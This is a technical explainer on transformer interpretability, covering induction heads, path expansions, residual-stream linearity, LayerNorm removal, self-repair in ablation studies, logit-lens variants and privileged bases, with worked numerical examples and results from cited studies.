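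Olsson and colleagues later used the random-token test to define induction heads. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head must attend to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current or recent tokens, and raise the logit of the token it attends to. The definition doesn't depend on how the head works, so researchers can apply it to large models whose weights are hard to analyse.

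"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning as how much lower a model's loss (its prediction error) is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (units of loss) in a short window of training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in the same window. The change also made the models worse at some predictions, such as "Mrs Potter" in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" twice.

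Removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of this in-context learning. That is strong causal evidence for those models, but the researchers did not run the same test on their largest ones. They also note that models may learn to compose layers in general during the window, in which case forming induction heads would be only one of several new abilities.

In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested more strictly whether the simple two-head mechanism accounts for what the heads do. They used a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They kept the paths that matter under this explanation and, on every other path into the induction heads, substituted activations from an unrelated text. If the explanation were complete, the loss would not change.

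On tokens where induction tends to help, the model's loss was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received only the unrelated text. The table shows how much of this 0.053 increase each account recovered, first for each kind of input separately and then for all three together.

| Account of what feeds the induction heads | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account: embeddings for queries and values, previous-token head for keys | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
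| Add the other first-layer heads, with attention patterns from unrelated text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also treat three heads as attending only to their own token when forming queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Leave those three heads and the previous-token head intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |

The simple account recovered only about a third of the effect. Much of what it omitted is mundane. Several first-layer heads attend mainly to their own token, or to earlier copies of it, re-encoding it in a predictable way that the induction heads have learned to use. The induction heads also seem to match more than one token, so " D" followed by "urs" is a better match than "urs" alone. The last row recovers the most but explains less, because it leaves several first-layer heads unchanged.

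Trained models also copy in units larger than a token. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that, alongside token-level heads, models have heads that attend to the ends of multi-token words and copy whole words or their meanings. When the researchers disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word.

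### A bug in the composition measure

Elhage and colleagues found their induction heads by measuring composition between every pair of heads in the two layers. For K-composition the measure is

‖W_QK^h2 W_OV^h1‖ / (‖W_QK^h2‖ ‖W_OV^h1‖),

where ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The value is high if the second head's keys read from the directions to which the first head writes. For Q-composition, W_QK^h2 is transposed, and for V-composition W_OV^h2 takes its place. The researchers then subtracted the value expected for random matrices. In the model they examined most closely, only K-composition stood out, and all of it involved a single previous-token head.

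They later found a bug in this calculation. Their code avoided multiplying large matrices by moving a factor from one end of the product to the other. This is valid for eigenvalues, as in the copying test, but not for the Frobenius norm. Take

P = [ 0 1 ; 0 0 ] and Q = [ 1 0 ; 0 0 ],

with semicolons separating the rows. PQ contains only zeros, so its norm is 0, but QP equals P and has a norm of 1.

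The faulty formula happened to measure how much a second-layer head's queries use the directions the first-layer head writes to. An induction head should score highly because it compares the current token with a copied one. The formula therefore made induction heads stand out and filtered out other kinds of composition.

The corrected diagram still shows strong K-composition with the previous-token head, but it shows more composition elsewhere. Two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. This fits the Redwood team's finding, in a different model, that matching on several tokens explains more than matching on one. The bug affected no other diagram in the paper.

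### How much virtual heads contribute

Even if each virtual head has a small effect, all 144 together could matter. Researchers can't switch off a virtual head directly, because it is a term in the expanded equation and not a separate part of the running model. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by running the model several times on the same text.

The first run records all the attention patterns, and every later run reuses them. In the second run, the researchers save each head's output and add zeros to the stream instead. Only the direct path reaches the logits, and every saved output comes from the embeddings alone. The third run adds these saved outputs to the stream, so its loss reflects the direct path and all single-head terms. In that run, the heads also compute new outputs from the fuller stream. A fourth run adds those outputs, which brings in the virtual heads and, in a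 two-layer model, completes the sum.

Subtracting the losses of successive runs shows how much each group of terms helps. The drop from the second run to the third comes from the single heads, and the drop from the third to the fourth comes from the virtual heads. The virtual heads' contribution was small in the model the researchers studied. Among the single heads, those in the second layer mattered more, so the researchers recommend concentrating on second-layer heads when trying to understand such a model.

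The method isolates only V-composition, so composition as a whole may still be important. All the runs use attention patterns from the intact model, which preserves the effects of Q- and K-composition. In the third run, for example, an induction head still attends to the right token, even though the previous-token head it relies on has no path of its own through the induction head.

Elhage and colleagues suspect that virtual heads matter more in larger models, partly because the number of virtual heads grows with the square of the number of layers for pairs of heads and with the cube for triples. An ordinary head also seems too large for small jobs such as tracking whether a text is in the past or present tense, and a virtual head could be enough for these.

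One very small model relies on V-composition. Adhikari's name-finding task simplifies indirect object identification, in which a model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went out, John gave a drink to". The vocabulary has six names and two marker tokens, and the model has an eight-dimensional residual stream and no normalisation. Without positional embeddings, the one-layer model with two heads was right about 70% of the time instead of 100%.

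Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, which performed about as well as the one-layer, two-head model. To find out which kind of composition it used, he subtracted the first layer's output from the input to the second head's queries, keys or values, one at a time.

| First layer's output removed from | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) | Share of the 60 sequences |
|---|---|---|
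| Queries | about 100 | all 60 |
| Values | about 93.3 | 56 |
| Keys | about 26.7 | 16 |

These results show the model depends on both Q- and V-composition. (The abstract of Adhikari's 2026 conference version names queries and keys instead, which doesn't match these figures.) The results are less useful for judging how much each kind contributes. Guessing between the two names would give 50% accuracy, so accuracy near zero means the removal made the model choose the wrong name, not just lose information. In an eight-dimensional stream, removing a whole layer's output probably gives the second head inputs unlike any in its training.

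### From 169 paths to 23 trillion

At each layer, a path either goes through one of the H heads or stays in the residual stream, so it has 1 + H choices. Across L layers, this gives (1 + H)^L paths. Two layers of 12 heads have 13² = 169 paths. GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 13¹², or about 2.3 × 10¹³, not counting paths through its MLP layers.

Most of these paths pass through many heads. The number that pass through exactly l heads is C(L, l) H^l, where C(L, l) is the number of ways to choose l layers out of L. With 12 layers of 12 heads, there is one path through no heads, 144 through one and 9,504 through two, while more than three quarters of all paths go through 11 or 12. These counts cover only the logit sum. Expanding the attention score of one head in the twelfth layer produces 13¹¹ terms on the query side and as many on the key side, which makes about 3.2 × 10²⁴ query-key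 pairs.

As Elhage and colleagues acknowledge, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas had already derived the same path structure in *Attention is not all you need* (2021), but for a different purpose. They wanted to know what happens when attention layers are stacked without skip connections, the additions that create the residual stream. They proved that, under certain conditions, the vectors at all positions rapidly become identical. This is called rank collapse because a matrix whose rows are all the same has rank one.

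To measure it, they subtract from every position the one vector that best fits them all. Let r_L be the size of what remains after L layers. If β limits the size of the heads' weights, then

r_L ≤ (4βH / √d_head)^((3^L − 1)/2) · r_0^(3^L).

Each layer roughly cubes the remaining differences. If the constant in brackets were 1 and the differences began at 0.5, three layers would limit them to 0.125, then about 0.002, then about 7 × 10⁻⁹. This happens because positions with similar vectors also produce similar attention patterns. The differences between those patterns are roughly proportional to the square of the differences between the vectors, and they multiply vectors that themselves differ only slightly.

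The bound guarantees collapse only when the inputs start out similar and the weights are sufficiently small. It also applies to attention in which every position can attend to every other, which is not the case in decoder-only models. But Dong and colleagues saw collapse well outside the guaranteed range in experiments. When they removed the skip connections from three trained language models (BERT, ALBERT and XLNet), the vectors quickly became similar in all three.

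Skip connections avoid this because they add short paths. The path through no heads carries the original differences to the end unchanged, and the researchers proved that the collapse never happens for infinitely many settings of the weights. In their analysis, MLP layers can also slow the collapse, but layer normalisation has no effect.

Results from Dong and colleagues suggest that one could ignore most of the 23 trillion paths. They trained six-layer models with two or three heads per layer to memorise random labels, sort letters and find the outer points of a set, then made predictions using only samples of paths of a given length. Paths through one head had accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing. The researchers conclude that a transformer behaves like a collection of shallow networks.

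"Shallow" is misleading here because path length counts only how often information moves through values. An induction head's contribution is a path of length one, but the head needs two layers to find its target. In a 12-layer model, a path through a single head in the last layer can depend on attention patterns that took the 11 earlier layers to compute. Short paths may dominate the logit sum even though much of the difficulty is in the attention scores, which expand into even more terms.

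A sum of 23 trillion terms is probably no longer an explanation, since no one could read it. It also hides the original model's simpler structure. All those paths come from just 144 heads, but the expansion repeats each head's weights in trillions of terms. The expansion is most useful as a guide to which connections could exist, and researchers then need evidence about which of them matter. *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (2023) describes a test in which researchers name the paths they think matter, remove the contributions of the others and compare the model's behaviour before and after.

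In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) reduce the problem by tracing one prompt at a time. They start from the components that directly affect the answer. For each attention head involved, they split its score exactly into contributions from earlier components, on both the query and key sides, and search for a small set of contributions without which the head would no longer attend where it did. They then repeat this for the heads that made those contributions. On indirect object identification, GPT-2 small's circuits averaged about 85 components and 154 connections, counting each MLP layer as one component and the same component at different positions separately.

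These circuits are small enough to draw, but many of their connections still lack a clear meaning. The researchers had a language model describe each connection and tested whether the description picked out relevant text better than chance. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the descriptions passed, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. The test is easy to pass, since a vague description can beat chance. The circuits also change with the prompt, and in GPT-2 small they depend heavily on the order of the names.

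Small circuits can also leave out much of what a model does, even when the model has no MLP layers. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, found a circuit with three levels of composition that predicts the next argument name in a function's documentation. They believe they identified most of the circuit's core mechanics, but it recovered at most half of the model's performance.

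Heads may not be the best units for the sum. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides attention weights into interpretable components that usually span several heads. By the distributive law, the path sum is exact however the weights are split, so its exactness is no reason to prefer heads over these components.

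## In what sense the residual stream is linear

Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as having a "deeply linear structure". They contrast it with ResNets, the most similar architecture in wide use, which apply nonlinear functions on the stream itself or whenever a layer reads from it. Their method rests on an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. The final stream is a sum of vectors, one from the embedding and one from each component.
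2. Components read the stream through linear maps, apart from normalisation.
3. With the attention patterns frozen, the logits of an attention-only model are a linear function of the input tokens.
4. The logits are therefore a sum over paths, and researchers can study the paths one at a time.

Nobody disputes the sum, which follows from the way programmers build the model. The disagreement is about how much one can infer from it.

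### A sum of outputs that all depend on each other

The residual stream is linear in the list of layer outputs, each with a coefficient of 1, but John Hewitt argues in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that this gives researchers very little to work with. Suppose someone adds a vector v to the stream partway through the model, as people do to steer a model towards a topic. Every later layer then reads a different input and writes a different output, so the change in the stream at a later layer is not v or a simple function of v. The new stream is still a sum of layer outputs, but many of those outputs have changed.

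Hewitt adds that every neural network is linear in this sense. In a network without residual connections, each layer's output replaces the previous one, so the current state is still a weighted sum of all the outputs so far, with weight 1 on the latest and 0 on the rest.

Attention alone can cause the problem. Suppose a head attends equally to two positions whose streams each hold a single number, 1 and 0, and copies what it reads, so it writes 0.5. If the attention weights stayed the same, adding 1 to the first position would make the head write 0.5 × 2 = 1, an increase of 0.5. But if the addition also raises that position's attention score from 0 to 2 while the other score stays at 0, the weights become 0.88 and 0.12, and the head writes 0.88 × 2 = 1.76, an increase of 1.26.

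### What freezing recovers

The best reply is to hold the attention patterns and the normalisation scales at the values recorded on a given input. Each layer of an attention-only model is then a fixed matrix. If v lists the vectors added at every position after layer q, the logits change by exactly

(Id ⊗ W_U) · M_L · … · M_{q+1} · v, where M_l = Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h.

The sum in M_l runs over the heads in layer l, and the recorded scales are folded into the matrices. The later layers write different vectors, as Hewitt says, but the difference is a known matrix times v. Doubling v doubles the difference, and the effects of two added vectors add up. The frozen model is therefore linear in the stream at any earlier layer, which is a much stronger property than being a sum.

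This reply doesn't refute Hewitt's comparison with networks that lack residual connections. The product would still be linear if one deleted the Id from every M_l, so the linearity doesn't come from the residual stream. Residual connections contribute the shorter paths. Without them, the earlier two-layer model would have only the 144 paths that run through two heads, instead of 169.

The matrix product also holds for only one input at a time. It keeps the attention patterns fixed, but the real model recomputes them after someone adds v. In the example above, the frozen calculation gives an increase of 0.5, while the real model gives 1.26. For a very small v, the best linear approximation is the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives), which, unlike the frozen matrix, includes the effect of v on the attention weights.

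Derivatives can mislead too. Elhage and colleagues point out that when an induction head attends almost entirely to one position, small changes in the score barely affect its attention, so methods based on derivatives assign little importance to the previous-token head that made the match possible. The derivative of an attention weight a with respect to its score is a(1 − a). In the earlier "Dursley" example, "ley" had a score of 6 and a weight of 0.98, so the derivative is about 0.02. Extrapolating from this derivative, removing all 6 points would lower the weight by about 0.13, but the weight would actually fall from 0.98 to 0.10.

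Hewitt also denies that layers read and write linearly. He argues that beginning with a linear map does not make a function any more linear. He considers it empty to say that an MLP layer ignores certain directions, because its matrices can use every direction in the stream. This objection is fair for MLP layers but not for attention heads, whose value vectors have too few dimensions to draw on more than a small part of the stream.

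His argument about writing depends on where normalisation happens. He writes the MLP layer as

MLP(x) = Norm(W_2 σ(W_1 x)),

where σ is the nonlinear function, and concludes that the layer's output isn't linear even in its neurons, because normalisation comes last. In GPT-style models, as Heimersheim (2024) explains in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, normalisation instead acts on the stream as each layer reads it. The layer then writes W_2 σ(W_1 Norm(x)), which is linear in the neurons but not in x. This part of the objection therefore applies only to the minority of designs that normalise a layer's output. The main objection, about the added vector, doesn't depend on it.

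### What normalisation leaves behind

LayerNorm takes a vector x of d numbers, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and returns

((x − μ) / σ) ⊙ γ + β,

where γ and β are learned vectors and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by the fixed matrix Id − (1/d) 1 1^T, where 1 is the vector of all ones. This is a linear projection that removes one direction from the stream. Multiplying by γ is also linear, so one can fold both steps into the weights that follow, such as W_V or W_U, and β becomes a bias. RMSNorm, a simpler alternative, leaves out the mean and β. In both cases, all that remains is a division by one number per position each time a layer reads the stream.

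For example, (4, 0, 2, 2) has a mean of 2, so centring gives (2, −2, 0, 0). The standard deviation is about 1.41, and dividing by it gives (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0). If we double the original vector, the centred vector and the standard deviation both double, so the result is the same.

This makes the effect of each write depend on the size of the whole stream. Suppose a head writes a vector whose dot product with the unembedding direction for "fish" is 3, and the final stream has a standard deviation of 2. The head then adds 1.5 to the logit for "fish". If the other components write larger vectors and the standard deviation rises to 4, the same write adds only 0.75.

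Frozen scales fit easily into the path sum. A head reads W_V x_j / σ_j from position j, so one can replace each attention weight A_ij with A_ij / σ_j and keep the rest of the formula. Attention scores gain a factor of 1 / (σ_i σ_j). But every read along a path adds another factor. The direct path is divided once, before the unembedding, while a path through a virtual head is divided three times. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues warn that paths through different sets of layers are not easy to compare.

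### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Elhage and colleagues expected that models could use batch normalisation instead, which is linear after training because its scale is then fixed. Heimersheim tested a similar idea by replacing the changing scale in GPT-2 small with a constant. The scale varies little between tokens, except at the first token and at markers between documents, but replacing it everywhere at once still broke the model beyond repair. He succeeded by removing one normalisation at a time and fine-tuning the model in between, which took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU.

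The resulting model had a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, compared with 2.966 for a model fine-tuned in the same way but with LayerNorm kept. On The Pile, a more varied dataset, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. Heimersheim estimates that shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters would also raise the loss by 0.05.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to the whole GPT-2 family, up to 1.5 billion parameters. The table compares the resulting models on OpenWebText with models given the same amount of fine-tuning but with LayerNorm kept. The last column gives the increase in loss over the original GPT-2 models on a version of The Pile without certain unusual tokens.

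| GPT-2 model | OpenWebText loss with LayerNorm | OpenWebText loss without | Extra loss on filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.086 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.096 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.081 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

These averages hide a failure in the largest model. On the unfiltered Pile, the XL model without LayerNorm had a mean loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. Its median loss was close to the original's, so the difference comes from a few sequences on which it was extremely overconfident. More fine-tuning didn't close the smaller gaps in the table.

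The LayerNorm-free models were generally overconfident, partly because removing LayerNorm disabled the "confidence neurons" that adjust the model's confidence in the last MLP layer of the original GPT-2 medium. So the original models do make some use of the changing scale. Heimersheim takes the method's success as evidence that freezing the scale probably doesn't hide important behaviour. That seems reasonable for most predictions, but less so for the model's confidence.

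Removing LayerNorm made direct logit attribution exact. This common measurement estimates how much a component contributes to a logit by multiplying the component's output by the unembedding, using the recorded LayerNorm scale. Baroni and colleagues compared this estimate with the effect of subtracting a head's output from the final stream and recomputing the scale. The average error was about 49% of the average size of the true effect in the original GPT-2 small, and zero in the version without LayerNorm.

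Attribution patching, another approximation, uses derivatives to predict the effect of replacing an activation with its value on a different prompt. Researchers had often blamed LayerNorm for the method's errors, but the method was no more accurate in the model without LayerNorm. The remaining nonlinear parts, the attention softmax and the MLP layers, must therefore cause much of the error.

### Direct and total effects

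A component can help a prediction by writing towards the right token, or by writing something that later components use. Its direct effect is its contribution along the path straight from the component to the unembedding. Its total effect is the change in the logits when researchers remove (ablate) its output and let later components respond. In a frozen attention-only model, the total effect is the sum of all the paths through the component. In a real model, it also includes the effects of changes in attention patterns, scales and MLP outputs.

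McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that ablating a layer usually changed the logit by less than the layer's direct contribution to it, even though ablation also disrupts later components. This held in most layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. They gave the model prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays, and ablated a layer by replacing its output with its output on another prompt. When they ablated an important attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its contribution. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest when the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

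In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied the same effect in single heads on ordinary training text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is removed, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution, so that removing the head improved the prediction.

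Some of this repair comes from a change in the final scale and needs no response from any other component. Suppose the stream's unscaled score for the correct token is 40, of which the head supplies 2, and the final scale is 4. The logit is 40/4 = 10, and the head's direct effect, with the scale held fixed, is 2/4 = 0.5. Removing the head leaves a score of 38. If the stream also shrinks slightly, so that the scale falls to 3.9, the new logit is 38/3.9, or about 9.74. The logit falls by only 0.26, so the 2.5% drop in scale offsets nearly half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as rough.

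Erasure can produce the same pattern. If an early component adds x to a logit and a later one reads its output and adds −0.7x, removing the early component lowers the logit by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda traced much of the repair in final MLP layers to small sets of neurons that behave this way, and these neurons differ between prompts.

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-layer model in which six of the eight third-layer heads write vectors that point against the output of one first-layer head, together removing about 91% of it. To check that the six heads were responding to this output, the researchers hid it from the heads' values. After the third layer, 91% of the output then remained in the stream, compared with 12% normally.

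This erasure makes direct logit attribution misleading. After "I went to university at Michigan", the first-layer head appears to help predict "State". But when the researchers gave that head unrelated text as input, its apparent contribution stayed about the same, so it wasn't using the prompt to predict "State". In the path sum, the head's own term is positive, but the terms for the virtual heads it forms with the third-layer heads are negative and nearly cancel it. Every term is correct, but studying only the first leads to the wrong conclusion, so paths that are separate in the algebra may still need to be read together.

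A more recent account attributes much of self-repair to counterweights, directions that already push against a signal in the intact model and push less as it weakens, rather than to backups that ablation switches on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, gave four models pairs of true and false statements and found one or two neurons in each model that carried about half of its verdict. They moved this signal gradually from its normal value to its value on the opposite statement instead of deleting it. Of 81 later directions they tested, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and most of these were counterweights.

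The proportional response is evidence for approximate linearity within the range of values that normally occur, even in models with MLP layers. The architecture does not guarantee this linearity, and the response levelled off when Ahmad and colleagues pushed the signal beyond that range. Changes in normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they examined, compared with the 30% Rushing and Nanda reported. The two figures measure different things, because Ahmad and colleagues followed selected directions on a single task, while Rushing and Nanda averaged over heads on general text.

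Components that look like backups still make ablation hard to interpret. In GPT-2 small, eight known backup heads help complete sentences with the right name when the main heads are missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing one head at a time barely distinguishes them from other heads, but that they stand out once the three main heads are gone. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports 0.97 logits of repair in GPT-2 XL after ten heads that retrieve information from the text are removed. It attributes 0.51 of those logits to increased contributions from the remaining components, which it separates from the release of heads that suppress copying and from changes in the final scale. A component can therefore be important even if its total effect is small, and the model may not depend on a component whose direct effect is large.

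### What this means for the logit lens

According to *J-Space*, using the logit lens partway through the model amounts to asking what the model would predict if every later block added nothing. In the frozen matrix product above, this means keeping only the Id from each later layer, which discards every path through a later head. The partial sum is real, but calling it the model's current guess is an additional claim, because later layers may erase a token that the sum favours or produce the answer from a vector that has no meaning under the unembedding.

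Hewitt concludes that the architecture gives no reason in advance to trust the logit lens, and that researchers should judge it by its results. He accepts that the final layer's vector determines the logits linearly, and that residual connections may make it easier for models to learn functions for which additive methods work. Its results are mixed. Belrose and colleagues report in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that the logit lens gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on GPT-Neo-2.7B. It also fails on another model, BLOOM. They attribute part of the trouble to representational drift, in which different layers may represent the same feature differently.

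The tuned lens corrects for drift by training a separate linear map, plus a bias, for each layer so that its predictions match the model's final output. This makes its readings better predictions, but not necessarily better descriptions of what the layer is doing. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports critics' objection that the tuned lens tends to skip to the final answer on problems with unspoken intermediate steps. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) explains that the lens can also miss a head whose output points towards the answer only after a later MLP layer has transformed it.

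The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaces the later layers with their average effect. For each layer, the researchers compute how small changes in the stream alter the final stream at the same and later positions, and average these Jacobians over 1,000 prompts. The resulting matrix J_l gives the reading

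softmax(W_U norm(J_l x)).

Setting J_l to the identity gives the logit lens. Freezing the attention patterns while computing the Jacobians gave qualitatively similar results, which suggests that freezing loses little for this purpose. Averaging the Jacobians finds words that a vector tends to make the model produce across many contexts, so it doesn't reproduce the exact calculation on any one prompt. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the method is most informative from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Readings from earlier layers are noisy, and those from later layers mostly repeat the output the model is about to produce.

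## What a privileged basis is

The tables in the path sum have rows and columns for tokens, but none for the coordinates of the residual stream. The stream appears only inside products such as W_U W_OV W_E, so one can use the method without asking what the stream's 17th coordinate means, for example. Anyone who studies the stream directly has to ask what its coordinates mean, and the answer depends on whether the stream has a privileged basis.

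A basis for a d-dimensional space is a set of d directions from which one can build every vector in exactly one way. In two dimensions the usual basis consists of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the vector (1, −1) is one step along the first direction and one step backwards along the second. If we turn both basis directions clockwise by 45 degrees, the vector stays where it is but its coordinates become (√2, 0). The matrix that converts the old coordinates into the new ones is

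R = (1/√2) [ 1 −1 ; 1 1 ].

R is orthogonal, meaning R^T R = Id, so its inverse is its transpose and it preserves lengths and angles. Orthogonal matrices also include reflections, but the difference doesn't matter here, so "rotation" covers both.

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues wrote that a basis is privileged when some aspect of the architecture, such as ReLU, encourages features to align with the coordinate axes. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, for example whether a text is in French.

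### Why ReLU singles out its axes

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector 45° counterclockwise, we get (√2, 0). ReLU leaves this unchanged because it contains no negative numbers, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so the effect of ReLU depends on where the axes are.

A matrix can fail the same test. The matrix that sets the second coordinate to zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), but returns (1, −1) if we rotate the vector first and rotate it back afterward. However, a matrix's weights are adjustable, so we can replace W with R W R^{-1}, which has the same effect in the rotated coordinates as W had in the original ones. The architecture allows either matrix. ReLU has no weights to adjust, and the equivalent function in the rotated coordinates doesn't act on each coordinate separately.

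For MLP layers, *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) considers only permutation matrices, which reorder the neurons, because any change to the neurons' coordinates has to pass through the activation function. The same obstacle appears in the gated MLP layers of many current models, which multiply two hidden vectors entry by entry. *PrismQuant* (2026), a method for storing activations with fewer bits, rotates these hidden vectors to make them easier to compress. The weights before the gate cannot absorb the rotation, so the method has to perform it separately every time the model runs.

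### Changing the stream's coordinates

For the residual stream, the weights can absorb the change. Leave normalisation aside for the moment and let R be any invertible matrix. Replace every matrix W that writes to the stream with R W, and every matrix W that reads from it with W R^{-1}. The writers are W_E, each head's W_O and each MLP layer's second matrix, together with any position vectors and output biases. The readers are each head's W_Q, W_K and W_V, each MLP layer's first matrix, and W_U. The new model computes the same function as the old one:

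1. The stream at each position starts as R W_E t, which is R times its old value x.
2. A layer that used to read W x now reads W R^{-1} R x = W x. Its queries, keys, values and neurons are therefore the same as before, and so are its attention patterns.
3. A layer that used to write y now writes R y. The stream becomes R x + R y = R (x + y), which is again R times its old value.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat through all the layers. At the end, the unembedding gives W_U R^{-1} R x = W_U x, so the logits are unchanged.

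The softmax and the activation functions cause no difficulty because they act only on numbers that a reader has already produced. But as *ARO* (Gong, Zazo et al., 2026) points out, every layer must use the same R, because step 3 adds two vectors that have to be in the same coordinates.

For example, suppose the stream is (2, 1) and a component reads it with weights (3, 1), which gives 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. Let R = [ 1 1 ; 0 1 ], which is invertible but not a rotation. It changes the stream to (3, 1) and the reading weights to (3, −2), and the result is still 3 × 3 − 2 × 1 = 7.

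The path sum is also unaffected. In the OV circuit, for example, each R cancels with an R^{-1}: (W_U R^{-1})(R W_OV R^{-1})(R W_E) = W_U W_OV W_E. These products of weights therefore don't depend on the choice of coordinates, but individual entries of the stream do. Querying a model can't reveal which coordinates it uses, because models that differ only by R give identical outputs for every prompt. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) uses this symmetry to prove limits on how much of a hidden model's weights an attacker can recover.

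### What normalisation allows

Normalisation rules out most choices of R. In the last example, R changed the length of the stream vector from √5 to √10. A component that divided by the length before reading would have computed about 3.13 from the original vector and 2.21 from the new one.

Rotations preserve length, so they still work with the simplest form of RMSNorm. If N(x) divides x by its root mean square, then N(Rx) = R N(x), and a reader gets W R^{-1} R N(x) = W N(x) as before. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove this for the full transformer. They use it to rotate the stream so that its most important directions come first, then delete the last coordinates. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 while keeping 99% of its performance on a set of standard tasks. (SliceGPT uses a different rotation for each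 block, so it has to add a matrix to the stream between blocks to convert the coordinates.)

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied a random rotation to a trained language model. The model's RMSNorm had a single gain, one learned number that multiplies the whole vector. The model's loss was about 3.02 nats, and the rotation changed it by far less than retraining with a different random seed would.

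Most models instead learn a separate gain for each coordinate, and stretching coordinates by different amounts doesn't commute with rotation. With gains of 2 and 1, (1, −1) becomes (2, −1). If we first rotate it to (√2, 0), the gains produce (2√2, 0), and rotating back gives (2, −2). Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that when the gains distinguish every pair of coordinates, one can only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs, and finds that this condition held in all five public models he checked. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which would change if only some of the signs were flipped, so one can reorder the coordinates but must flip either all the signs or none.

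These restrictions apply to the weights as the model's developers store them. Folding the gains into the reading matrices, as described earlier, lets the stream rotate freely again. For LayerNorm, one can also build the mean subtraction into the writing matrices. If every vector added to the stream has a mean of zero, the sum does too, so LayerNorm reduces to RMSNorm.

| Normalisation | Allowed changes to the stored weights | Allowed after folding |
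|---|---|---|
| None | any invertible matrix | any invertible matrix |
| RMSNorm with one gain | rotations | rotations |
| RMSNorm with a gain per coordinate | reordering and sign flips | rotations |
| LayerNorm | reordering, and flipping all signs together | rotations |

If one folds in LayerNorm's gains but keeps the mean subtraction, only the all-ones direction remains special. According to *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024), the allowed rotations are then those that leave the all-ones vector unchanged. The practical effect seems small. When Gong and colleagues rotated a small untrained transformer with ordinary LayerNorm, its predictions barely changed. Gains normally start at 1, so this experiment provides little evidence about models that have learned unequal gains.

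The gains can't be folded into a weight matrix in designs that normalise a layer's output before adding it to the stream. Such a layer writes diag(γ) N(W_O z), where z is the head's result, N is the normalisation, and diag(γ) multiplies each coordinate by its gain. N sits between the gains and W_O, the only matrix that could absorb them. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that rotating the stream then changes the function the model computes, unless the gains are all equal. These models therefore have a privileged basis built into their residual stream.

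Reordering and sign flips alone are enough to make a coordinate's label arbitrary. In Sweeney's example, coordinate 17 of one model may be minus coordinate 203 of another that computes exactly the same function. To show how much this can matter, he relabelled the coordinates of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and moved an adapter, a small set of add-on weights trained for one task, from the original to the relabelled version. With the correct order and signs, the adapter's accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 94.5% in the original model. With the correct order but no sign flips, it was 52.3%, no better than the model without the adapter.

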